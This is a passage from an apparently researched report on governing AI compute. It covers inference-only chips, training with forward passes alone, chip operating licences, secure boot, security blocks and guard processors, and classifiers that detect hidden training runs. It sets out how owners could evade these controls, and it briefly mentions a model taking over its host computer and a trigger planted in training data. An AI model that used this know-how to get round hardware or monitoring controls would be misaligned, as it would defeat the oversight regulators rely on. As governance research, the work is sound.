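The company justified this gamble by arguing that a chip without general programmability could fit far more circuits for matrix multiplication, which it estimated use only 2.7 billion of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3%. This overstates how much space such a chip would save, because much of the remaining 96.7% is memory and wiring that any accelerator needs to supply its arithmetic circuits with data.

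Even in 2024, Sohu was less rigid than the list suggests. In the same announcement, Etched promised to publish its software, down to the kernels, and said customers could write their own transformer layers. Sohu would therefore have accepted new programs, at least for transformers.

By the time Etched had a product, it no longer advertised the limit. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), published in June, reports working chips and describes them as hardware for inference in general, without using the name Sohu. According to Converge Digest's *Etched Emerges from Stealth with $800M Raised for AI Inference Systems* (2026), the company says its systems run Mamba, a state-space model. A press release in StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* (2026) also claims that they run "non-transformer designs". None of these accounts explains whether Etched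 changed the circuits or found that the original ones could do more. Writing as an investor, Hamid attributes the broader aim to changes in the market in *Etched* (2026).

Restricting Etched's chip to transformers would have done little for safety. Etched counted every state-of-the-art model of 2024 as a transformer, including ChatGPT and Gemini, so the chip would have run the most capable systems available. It would also have excluded a tool for protein research.

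### A chip for inference

OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip with Broadcom to run all kinds of language models, including other developers' (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip "isn't designed for training new models", and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls it "inference only".

Jalapeño is a programmable ASIC. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) visited OpenAI's laboratory and described the chip's design in *OpenAI Jalapeño*. It multiplies matrices in a systolic array, as Google's TPU does. Vector circuits handle 32-bit floating-point numbers, and scalar circuits handle ordinary program logic. OpenAI's engineers showed the visitors the chip running the video game *Doom* at 36 frames per second and a liquid-flow simulation in 32-bit numbers. Codex, OpenAI's coding system, had written both programs.

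Each new family of language models needs its own kernels. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company brought three open-weight models, one of its own and two from other developers, to high performance within two months, although none was in the original plan. On these models, OpenAI measured Jalapeño's peak work per watt at 1.5 to 1.9 times that of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark running, but OpenAI supplied the numbers, and they consider NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison. If the gains are real, OpenAI got them by designing the chip for inference, without having to make training impossible.

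Google used the same core design for its TPUv4i inference chip and its TPUv4 training chip, which also suggests that "inference chip" can be a product category rather than a physical limit.

### What training adds

During inference, a model layer with weight matrix W receives a matrix of activations X, with one row per token, and computes Y = XW. Training starts with the same forward pass. The chip then computes the loss L, a single number that measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find how a slight change in each weight would change L.

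The layer receives a matrix G from the layer after it, which gives the effect on L of a small change in each entry of Y. From this the chip computes

∂L/∂X = GWᵀ

∂L/∂W = XᵀG

where ᵀ means that rows and columns have changed places. The layer passes ∂L/∂X back to the layer before it. The other result, called the gradient, shows how to improve the layer's own weights. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple η of it:

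W ← W − η ∂L/∂W

For each weight matrix, training takes three matrix multiplications where inference takes one. With 4,096 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each of the three takes 137 billion FLOP, or 139 microseconds on an H100. The same circuits can do all three, and a kernel that multiplies the inputs X by the weights W needs little change to multiply Xᵀ by the output gradients G.

| Step | In inference | In training | Can a designer remove it? |
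|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | XW | XW, GWᵀ and XᵀG | No, inference uses the same circuits |
| Arithmetic on single numbers | Functions between the layers | The same functions and their derivatives | No, both use additions, multiplications and exponentials |
| Storing intermediate results | Data about the context so far | Activations of every layer until the backward pass | Only with less memory, which also limits model size and context |
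| Exchange between chips | Partial results, if a model spans several chips | Partial results and gradients | Only with slower links, which also slow large models |
| Writing weights | Once, to load a model | After every step | Yes, by fixing the weights at manufacture |

Writing weights is the only training step that a designer can remove without hindering inference, but removing it ties the chip to one model, as on the HC1. A chip that can load any model has to accept new weights, so it can also store the weights that a training step produces. Less memory or slower links would hinder training, but also inference with the largest models, which is what customers buy these chips for.

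Low-precision arithmetic is a more promising way to block training. A 4-bit floating-point number in the MXFP4 format can be 1 or 1.5 but nothing in between, so a training step that should raise a weight from 1 to 1.001 has no effect. Developers avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights and rounding it for the multiplications. A chip with only 4-bit circuits would be bad at training, but the host computer's processor could keep the precise copy and apply the small updates.

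Jalapeño does not have this handicap, because its vector circuits can update weights in 32-bit numbers. It also has ample memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight: two each for the weight and its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A model with 70 billion weights would therefore need about 1.12 terabytes, not counting activations. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists 216 gibibytes (232 gigabytes) of memory per chip, so five chips could hold that much.

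The links are also fast enough for training. Each Jalapeño can send 600 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its group of 128, and 200 gigabytes per second across a system of 2,048. Sending a 140-gigabyte set of updates for the same model would take about a quarter of a second within the group and 0.7 seconds across the system. An H100 takes about a third of a second over its fastest links.

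Jalapeño's limit on training thus appears to come from its software and its design priorities. OpenAI writes that software, so it could remove the software limit itself by writing kernels for the backward pass, though training might still be inefficient. The published peak of 13.4 quadrillion FLOP/s is for MXFP4, and the specifications give no rate for the 16-bit numbers that many training runs use. No published test shows Jalapeño training a model. OpenAI plans to keep using chips from NVIDIA and others for training, a business decision it could reverse.

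### Training without a backward pass

A chip that somehow lacked a backward pass could still train models to some extent. In 2023, Malladi and co-authors at Princeton introduced MeZO, a method that estimates how to change the weights from forward passes alone. Let θ stand for all the weights of a model and z for a list of random numbers of the same length. MeZO moves the weights a tiny distance ε along z, measures the loss, and then does the same in the opposite direction. The difference gives the slope along z:

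g = (L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)) / 2ε

The update is θ ← θ − ηgz. If moving along z raised the loss, the weights move the other way. The chip doesn't need to store activations, and it can regenerate z from a short seed, so MeZO needs little more memory than inference. Malladi and co-authors fine-tuned a model with 30 billion weights on one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which could fit only a 2.7-billion-weight model with ordinary training.

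MeZO's drawback is that two forward passes give only the slope in one random direction. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes and gives the slope for every weight, so MeZO needs many more steps. It works for fine-tuning, where a capable model needs only modest adjustment, but it would be far too slow for training a large model from scratch.

Evolution strategies extend the idea by trying many random changes to the weights at each step, scoring each resulting variant of the model, and moving the weights towards the changes that scored well. The score can be as simple as whether an answer was correct. In 2025, Qiu et al. used this method to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 variants per step. Later that year, Sarkar et al. restricted the random changes to the form AB, as in a LoRA. All the variants could then share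 one copy of the original weights, and training ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference.

In principle, an inference chip with rewritable weights could fine-tune a model with little more than its existing inference kernels. Even a hard-wired chip could help to train its own adapters, since it can load different values of A and B and produce answers for scoring. Neither method gives the owner a new frontier model, but both weaken the claim that an inference-only chip never trains, because a chip that scores variants for an evolution strategy is only running inference. The section on recognising workloads discusses whether measurements could distinguish this kind of training from ordinary inference.

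### Reinforcement learning runs largely on inference

Inference also makes up a large part of much current training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a research post on state-space models, describes this stage of development as "extremely inference-heavy".

The times for a single matrix show why. Suppose an H100 writes 64 answers at once, each 64 tokens long. It has to fetch the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix once for each of the 64 token positions, at 10 microseconds each, or 640 microseconds in total. Training on the answers' 4,096 tokens takes three multiplications of 139 microseconds each, or 417 in total. Writing the answers therefore takes about 60% of the combined time but only a quarter of the arithmetic. Writing more answers at once would lower that share of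 the time, while longer answers would raise it because the chip also has to read back the growing context.

A developer could run this work on inference chips and use a smaller number of GPUs for the backward passes, sending the new weights to the inference chips after each round. A regulator that counted only the GPUs would miss more than half of the computing time in this example. The inference chips would still need updates from the GPUs, so a limit on training chips would slow the developer down, but by less than one would expect from the GPUs' share of the computing time.

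A hard-wired chip is less useful for this purpose because it cannot load the new weights. It can still generate text for training other models. At 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 would produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day, although text from an 8-billion-weight model from 2024 would be of little use for training a frontier model.

### Would a locked chip be safer?

The safety argument is strongest for a chip like the HC1. Its owner cannot load a more capable model or retrain the wired-in weights. A thief gets only one known model, and a buyer abroad cannot add the chip to a training cluster. Evaluators could test the model before manufacture and know that every chip contains the same weights. If the model took over the host computer, as in the scenario Ma and Forzani consider, it could not rewrite those weights or copy a successor into the chip.

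A chip that is merely sold for inference offers few of these assurances. Its owner can load any model that fits, including a stolen one or one without safety training. Inference can also be dangerous, and a ban on training would not stop someone from running thousands of copies of a capable model to attack computer networks.

Hard-wiring a model also makes its flaws permanent. If researchers find a way to make the model give dangerous instructions, or discover that someone planted a hidden trigger in its training data, the developer cannot correct the weights. A cloud company can withdraw a faulty model from all its users in an afternoon, but the owner of a hard-wired chip can keep running the model offline for as long as the hardware lasts. Replacing the chip would take at least the two months that Taalas claims for a new model, plus delivery time, and an owner who liked the old model could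 decline the replacement.

Filters on the host computer could block some dangerous requests, but the owner controls that computer. AMD intends to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with Instinct GPUs, which run whatever program they receive. Such a system would contain both a processor that can run only its built-in model and GPUs that can train new ones.

A developer could repair a hard-wired model by distributing an adapter that corrects the fault, but anyone with access to the chip could also load an adapter that removes the model's refusals. Taalas could leave out support for adapters, but it would then lose both the ability to make repairs and the customers who want to tailor the model. It could instead build a chip that accepts only adapters signed by the developer. This would still allow repairs, but the model's behaviour would depend on who holds the signing key and whether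 the chip checks signatures reliably.

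## How could a chip require permission before it computes?

Requiring a developer's signature on adapters achieves nothing if the owner can replace the program that checks the signature. An operating licence, which lets a chip run at full speed until the licence expires, has the same weakness. Both checks have to begin in a part of the chip that the owner cannot rewrite.

### From the root of trust to signed firmware

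A digital signature involves two keys. The signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the message, but cannot use that key to sign anything. If a single bit of the message changes, the check fails.

A chip with secure boot checks such a signature every time it starts. The first code it runs is in memory that nobody can alter after manufacture. This code and the keys stored with it form the root of trust, which *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes as the first link in a chain of trust. The code reads the firmware from storage and checks its signature against the manufacturer's public key. The firmware starts only if the signature is valid, and it can then check the next program in the same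 way. According to an NVIDIA document quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), a dedicated security device does this for the H100.

Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so an owner could reinstall a version that the manufacturer signed before adding a licence check. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in memory whose value can only increase, such as a row of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. If someone finds a flaw in the firmware, the manufacturer releases a repaired version and raises the minimum, but any chip that isn't updated keeps the flaw.

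Regulators may also want to check remotely which firmware a chip is running. In a process called attestation, the chip records what it loaded at start-up and signs the record with its own private key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI accelerators both to verify their start-up from a hardware root of trust and to store the measurements for attestation.

Secure boot only ensures that the chip runs the manufacturer's firmware, which then lets the owner run any program. A licensing scheme adds a condition, either in that firmware or in the chip's circuits.

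### Licence, meter and penalty

In 2024, Kulp and co-authors at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues divide the scheme into three parts. A licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts that work, and a penalty either shuts the chip down or slows it when the allowance is used up. The chip needs no connection to a regulator because the owner can carry the licence to it as a small file.

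Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed account of a renewal:

1. The chip generates a random number of 128 bits, called a challenge or nonce.
2. The owner sends the challenge to whoever grants permission, such as a regulator.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for that challenge with its private key and returns it.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and checks that the licence matches the challenge.
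5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The challenge prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. Even if a million chips each used 10,000 challenges twice a day for five years, the next challenge would have about a 1 in 10^25 chance of repeating an earlier one.

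Petrie's 2024 design relies on numbered licences instead. Each licence names one chip, and the chip rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. The chip can store that last number in the same kind of one-way memory that prevents rollback, but Petrie guesses that current chips have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of it. If each licence used up one bit and 100 bits were free, a licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

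Both designs stop the chip unless someone renews its permission, so a regulator does not have to find a smuggled chip or send it a signal, which could not reach a chip in a shielded room without internet access. However, a chip that loses power also loses its unused allowance. Saving that allowance would require rewritable memory that the owner could not restore to an earlier state.

### What the meter counts

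Suppose a licence allows 10^21 FLOP and a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 40% of an H100's peak rate for ordinary 16-bit matrices. The licence then lasts

10^21 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

The same licence would last much longer on a chip that generates text for one user. In the earlier example, the chip took 10 microseconds to fetch a weight matrix and could do only 33.6 million FLOP in that time, or about 3.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^21 FLOP would last more than nine years. A FLOP meter therefore restricts training far more than this kind of inference, without any need to detect which workload is running.

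Other meters would treat the two workloads more alike. The table assumes the chip runs at 1.7 billion clock cycles per second and draws 700 watts.

| What the meter counts | Amount used in 29 days of training | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10^21 | Integer arithmetic, and the difference between a 4-bit and a 32-bit operation |
| Clock cycles | 4.3 × 10^15 | How much arithmetic the chip does in each cycle |
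| Energy | 486 kilowatt-hours | Gains in efficiency, which give the owner more FLOP per joule |
| Time | 2.5 × 10^6 seconds | Whether the chip is busy or idle |

Petrie prefers to measure licences in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip is in use. A chip also usually has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. Counting time directly would require a clock that the owner cannot adjust. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, or just under a week at the clock speed assumed here.

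O'Gara and colleagues also suggest metering how much data the chip moves to memory or to other chips. Traffic between chips would indicate training or inference across many chips, which the four meters in the table cannot distinguish from work on a single chip. Using several meters together would also make tampering harder, since an attacker would have to make the false readings consistent with each other.

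A limit on each chip does not cap the size of a training run. If 10,000 chips each have a licence for 10^21 FLOP, together they can perform 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, in 29 days. No single chip could detect this, so the regulator would have to add up the licences it had issued to each company and to any partners that might be pooling their chips.

The size of the allowance also determines how quickly a regulator can halt work in an emergency. A chip that has just renewed its licence can keep running for another 29 days, or longer if the owner has saved up licences. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Smaller allowances would shorten the delay but require more renewals. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need about 3,500 renewals a day with 29-day licences and 100,000 with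 daily ones.

The mechanism could slow an expired chip instead of stopping it completely. If the chip fell to 1% of its normal speed, its owner could still start it, test it and save data, but the next 10^21 FLOP would take nearly eight years. An owner of many chips would keep some useful capacity, because 10,000 chips at 1% do as much arithmetic as 100 at full speed.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

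If the firmware checks the licence, an attacker who defeats that one mechanism can use the whole chip without a licence. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block generates its own challenges, checks its own licences and keeps its own allowance.

Each block also performs a small but necessary part of the chip's normal work. For example, it might route data packets, sending each one left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing this work. Removing the block doesn't help the attacker, because the chip would still lose that function.

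The circuit that checks signatures in each block needs about 9,000 logic gates. Allowing four transistors per gate and some room for the other parts, Petrie estimates that a block needs at most 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The design work may cost more than the silicon, since engineers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded chip without delaying its signals.

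An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness in a computer system, but Petrie argues that the blocks would force an attacker to defeat every one of them. If an attacker could disable any given block without damage 99.9% of the time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 without damage would be about 1 in 22,000.

This calculation depends heavily on the blocks being independent. A mistake in the block's design would appear in every copy, so anyone who found it could defeat them all the same way. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, some with different signature methods and some with no cryptography.

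A block without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret bits, which the regulator also knows. Each challenge specifies 50 bits that the licence must contain. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would have learned at most 5,000 bits, so about 25 of the next 50 would still be unknown. Trying every combination would take 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

Attackers may not need to open every block. Manufacturers commonly sell large accelerators with a few faulty cores switched off, so a chip could remain useful with some blocks unopened if those blocks controlled only individual cores. Petrie asks auditors to confirm that several blocks guard each path for data and computation.

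Renewing the licences would also require a billion signatures per round for a data centre of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each. If the licences were daily, the regulator would have to produce about 11,600 signatures per second. The challenges from one chip would total 160 kilobytes. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes, which suggests a chip with fewer blocks. Operators who keep a data centre disconnected for security may object to sending out even this much data, because they cannot easily tell whether random-looking numbers contain secrets.

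### A guard beside the accelerator

The third design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is meant to enforce rules that can change. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes rules that several parties could agree on and later revise. These could govern the type and size of computations or require compliance with a licensing scheme. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out how to build the design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study for ARIA, a British government research agency.

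A guarantee processor, a small secure computer beside the accelerator, monitors whether the accelerator's work follows the rules. It can then sign a certificate of compliance, so the developer doesn't have to show its model to an inspector. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have enough computing power to repeat the work of one of the 192 main cores on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's total. Because the processor is small and need not be especially fast, its designers could publish the plans for others to inspect. The processor would accept new rules only with the approval of designated parties.

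A secure enclosure protects the processor, the accelerator and the connections between them. It may surround a single chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. If inspectors have access and are checking only past behaviour, the enclosure just needs to show signs of tampering. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in.

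IBM and Private Machines sell protected computers with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic devices. Nobody has publicly broken their current products, though researchers have broken an older IBM model. AI accelerators are harder to protect this way because they give off far more heat and need repairs. False alarms would also be expensive. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in 1,000 years, a data centre with 100,000 of them would lose about two accelerators a week.

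Some versions add an interlock, which forces data entering or leaving the accelerator to pass through the guarantee processor. The processor can then check the data directly instead of relying on the accelerator's reports, and can hold data back if the work breaks a rule. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the interlock into the network card, because other companies can make one without help from the accelerator's manufacturer.

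An interlock in the network card would catch a training run spread across a data centre, but a job inside a single server could bypass it, because the H100's fastest links connect it to neighbouring chips without going through the card. Those links carry 900 gigabytes per second, while a modern network card carries up to 100. To observe a job inside a single server, the guarantee processor would also have to read the accelerator's memory.

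Ansari prefers an enclosed processor to security blocks when the opponent is strong, since engineers can protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of circuits across an exposed chip. But the processor is a single point of failure, and Ansari points out that nobody has published how much sending all of an accelerator's data through it would slow the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne want the hardware not to raise the total cost of a data centre significantly. As a rough guess, they consider an increase significant at 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% where regulation requires the system and 20% where it has high-level support.

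### What exists today

Petrie infers from NVIDIA's description of the H100 that the chip has the security features that firmware-based licensing needs, although it is unclear how much protected memory is free to record used licences. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly also contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors for security and other internal tasks, and new firmware could make some of them check licences.

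The H100 already counts FLOP, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest way to build a meter but the weakest against an attacker, because engineers designed them to find faults and software can reach them through the firmware.

NVIDIA's confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, can provide evidence of what a chip has run. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using such features to build a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Mithril had demonstrated hardware-backed controls with the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, in 2023. But as Petrie and Aarne note, an owner can avoid the record by running different software outside the protected environment, so the technique can verify work but cannot prevent it.

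Under Intel On Demand, a commercial product cited by O'Gara and colleagues, customers had to buy licences to use certain functions of their chips. CNAS notes that Apple uses related protections to stop iPhones from installing unauthorised apps. These examples show that manufacturers can put such checks into mass-produced hardware. They are weaker evidence that the checks would stop a state or a smuggling ring, since a customer who defeated Intel's lock would only have saved a fee.

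No law yet requires an operating licence on AI chips. The closest candidate in the United States is the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December 2026 the act had the backing it needed for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Accounts of the version that a House committee passed in March differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a congressional committee's release, which states that the bill requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to include location tracking or remote shut-off. Neither account mentions operating licences.

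### Permission without knowledge of the program

An operating licence controls how much a chip computes and for whom, but not what it computes. A company could obtain licences for weather forecasting and use them to train a language model. The signatures would be valid, and the meter would count the same amount of arithmetic. The regulator can ask about the purpose in the licence application, as Petrie proposes, but the chip cannot check the answer.

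This hardly matters for some aims. An exporter who wants to disable stolen chips doesn't need to know what the thief intends to run. The simplicity is also an advantage, because the chip does not have to interpret programs and cannot misclassify a harmless one as forbidden.

A regulator could make each licence renewal depend on the chip's past behaviour. In one scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, auditors receive evidence of what the chip has run, and the owner gets a new licence only if that work followed the rules. With 29-day licences, a company could still run a forbidden program for almost a month before losing permission, which may be long enough to finish a training run.

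To block a program before it runs, the chip would need a licence that is valid only for certain model weights or approved workloads. Petrie leaves such licences to future work, and FlexHEG depends on a guarantee processor that can detect what the accelerator is doing.

### Tampering, stolen keys and old chips

Secure boot protects firmware well against attacks over a network but less well against someone with physical access to the chip. An attacker with the right equipment can sometimes disturb a chip so that a signature check gives the wrong result. Petrie accepts that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks but argues that they may be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That may deter a smuggler who wants to resell chips at a profit, but perhaps not a government.

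The security blocks are designed to resist a secret project with a $1 billion budget that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Their transistors sit beside the circuits they control, so trying to alter the transistors may destroy those circuits. On chips made with the newest processes, these features are also too small for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve. Nobody has yet tested whether these defenses work on a manufactured chip. Petrie treats defending against a hostile government as a more ambitious goal, because the government might have influenced the chip's design or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

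An attacker who stole the regulator's private key could sign unlimited licences that every chip would accept, without touching the chips. Petrie proposes keeping keys in specialised secure hardware, requiring signatures from several independent parties, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The regulator also needs backups, because if it lost every copy of a key, the chips that depend on that key would stop working permanently.

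Petrie's two designs differ in whether they could recover from the theft of the regulator's private key. The firmware design stores the matching public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with an update. The security blocks build the public key into the circuit, which prevents an owner from substituting another key but also prevents the regulator from replacing it after a theft. The thief could then authorize the affected batch of chips for as long as they work.

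None of these measures affects chips sold without them. A firmware update is the fastest remedy. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and add it to new and existing chips within a year. Owners would still have to install it. Governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could tie it to the warranty. A smuggler with no warranty and no plans to buy more chips would have little reason to comply.

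New circuits take longer to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all leading accelerators would take one to four years from when manufacturers start work. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari estimates six to eight years or more. FlexHEG's designers wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they favour parts that other companies can add to existing machines.

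The shorter estimate assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing fast. If it doubles every ten months and every new chip has the mechanism, unrestricted chips will make up half the total after ten months and a sixteenth after 40. If it doubles every 20 months, their share will take 80 months, or nearly seven years, to fall to a sixteenth.

Even then, the old chips will be as powerful as before. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips reached 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and 10,000 H100s without a licence check could still do so ten years from now if they still worked. Replacement therefore helps most with a rule aimed at the largest training runs of the day. The old hardware could reach a fixed FLOP threshold for much longer, and better algorithms would let its owners train better models with the same computation.

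### Locking the model instead of the chip

A developer can also restrict a model to authorised chips by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to a chip whose attestation shows that it is genuine and running approved firmware. The key can also depend on a physically unclonable function, a circuit that produces a number from tiny, accidental differences between chips. Other chips then cannot decrypt a copy of the weights.

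*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes model locking in a plan for a worldwide pause on large training runs, alongside offline licensing and tamper-proof caps on FLOP. Locking would contribute little to the pause itself, because it does not restrict the chip. An authorised chip can still train a new model, and an unauthorised one can run any model whose weights are public. Locking is more useful against theft, since a spy who copied the encrypted files would also need access to an authorised chip.

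A single failure can also do more damage with locked models than with licensed chips. An attacker who extracts a model's decrypted weights once can copy them to any number of machines, whereas one who defeats the licence check on a chip must repeat the work on the next, unless all the chips share the flaw.

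## Can a chip tell one AI workload from another?

A chip can enforce an operating licence without identifying what it is computing, but it can block particular workloads only if it can identify them. The difficulty depends on which workloads must be told apart. Distinguishing AI from other computing is easiest. Distinguishing training from inference is harder because both consist mostly of the same multiplications. Distinguishing a forbidden model from a permitted one is hardest because running two models of the same design can involve identical operations on different numbers.

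### What a chip can measure

Ansari cites a RAND analysis that proposes using the share of instructions that are multiply-accumulates (multiplications whose product is added to a running sum) as a simple sign of AI work. A database would have a low share. A climate simulation might have a high one, but number precision could help distinguish many simulations from language models, since many simulations calculate with 64-bit numbers while language models mostly use 16 bits or fewer.

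Memory traffic helps distinguish training from writing answers. With the 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix from earlier sections, a chip writing an answer for one user does about one FLOP for each byte it moves to or from memory. When it trains on 4,096 tokens at once, it does almost 1,400 FLOPs per byte. Reading a long prompt looks like training by this measure, so a monitor also needs signals that track the steps of training.

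| Signal | AI or other computing? | Training or inference? | Which model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of multiply-accumulates | High in AI, but also in many simulations | Similar in both | Little help |
| Number format | AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer | Training often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights | Little help, as many models share a format |
| Memory traffic | Weak evidence alone | Separates training from token-by-token answers, but not from reading prompts | Suggests the model's size |
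| Interconnect traffic | Weak evidence alone | Training chips exchange gradients at every step | Suggests how the model is divided among chips |
| Power over time | AI repeats the same few operations | Rises and falls with each training step | Can separate known designs, but hardly two versions of one design |

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Policy papers often cite 95% accuracy for workload classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) ambiguously describes this as accuracy at "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". Ansari repeats it as accuracy in identifying AI training. The underlying experiments did not compare AI with other computing, or training with inference.

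*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether classifiers could identify which neural network a job was training from GPU sensor readings. It used 3,430 labelled jobs from a supercomputer at MIT, covering 26 variants from ten families of network, such as ResNet for images and BERT for text. Seven sensors on each GPU recorded its utilisation, memory, temperature and power, and the classifiers were given one minute of these readings. The best classifier named the right variant 93% of the time with a minute from the middle of the job. With the first minute, the best result was about 83%, perhaps because many jobs begin the same way, by loading data.

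*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised the accuracy to just over 95% by summarising readings from the whole job. But a chip that has to refuse a forbidden job cannot wait until the job is over. The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs used several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided the 19,481 GPU recordings at random, so recordings of the same job could have ended up in both the training and test data.

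The 95% result therefore shows that a classifier can tell known network designs apart when nobody is hiding anything. It isn't evidence that a classifier can tell a safe version of a model from one retrained to obey dangerous requests, because both versions have matrices of the same size and their power and memory readings would be nearly the same.

More sensitive equipment might reveal more about a workload. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites earlier attacks that recovered a neural network's design, and even its weights, from physical signals such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions. A regulator with such equipment could recognise a particular model but could also steal it, a risk few developers would accept.

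### Training or inference

Three studies from 2026 tested whether a monitor can recognise training, each with the monitor at a different distance from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read the built-in counters of NVIDIA GPUs once per second. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

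Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. From 30 seconds of readings, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. They argue that training will always be detectable from its energy use, because training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computation as running inference on them.

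Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times per second and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the weights, because the chip spends most of that step waiting for memory and its power draw briefly drops.

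Kimpson and colleagues look for a rhythm in the power draw of a whole data centre. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange gradients, drawing about 30% less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats roughly once per second. Inference has no shared rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times. The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so Kimpson and colleagues track it with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A power meter that takes two readings per second would be enough.

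These results are good enough to help an inspector decide where to look, but stopping jobs automatically would require fewer false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training in 3.06% of cases and recognised 98.9% of real training. If one in 100 of the periods it examined involved training, only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Each period lasts 30 seconds, so a one-hour job contains 120 of them. If the errors were independent, a chip that stopped at the first alarm would interrupt about 98% of one-hour jobs that involved no training. In practice, the errors probably cluster in a few unusual kinds of work, so fewer customers would be affected, but those customers might find their chips unusable.

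A monitor can reduce false alarms by collecting evidence for longer. Kimpson and colleagues, for example, combine readings over a day. Their method could also flag innocent workloads, because servers that only read prompts, or that test a model on a large batch of questions, may have a regular cycle of their own.

### When the operator hides the training

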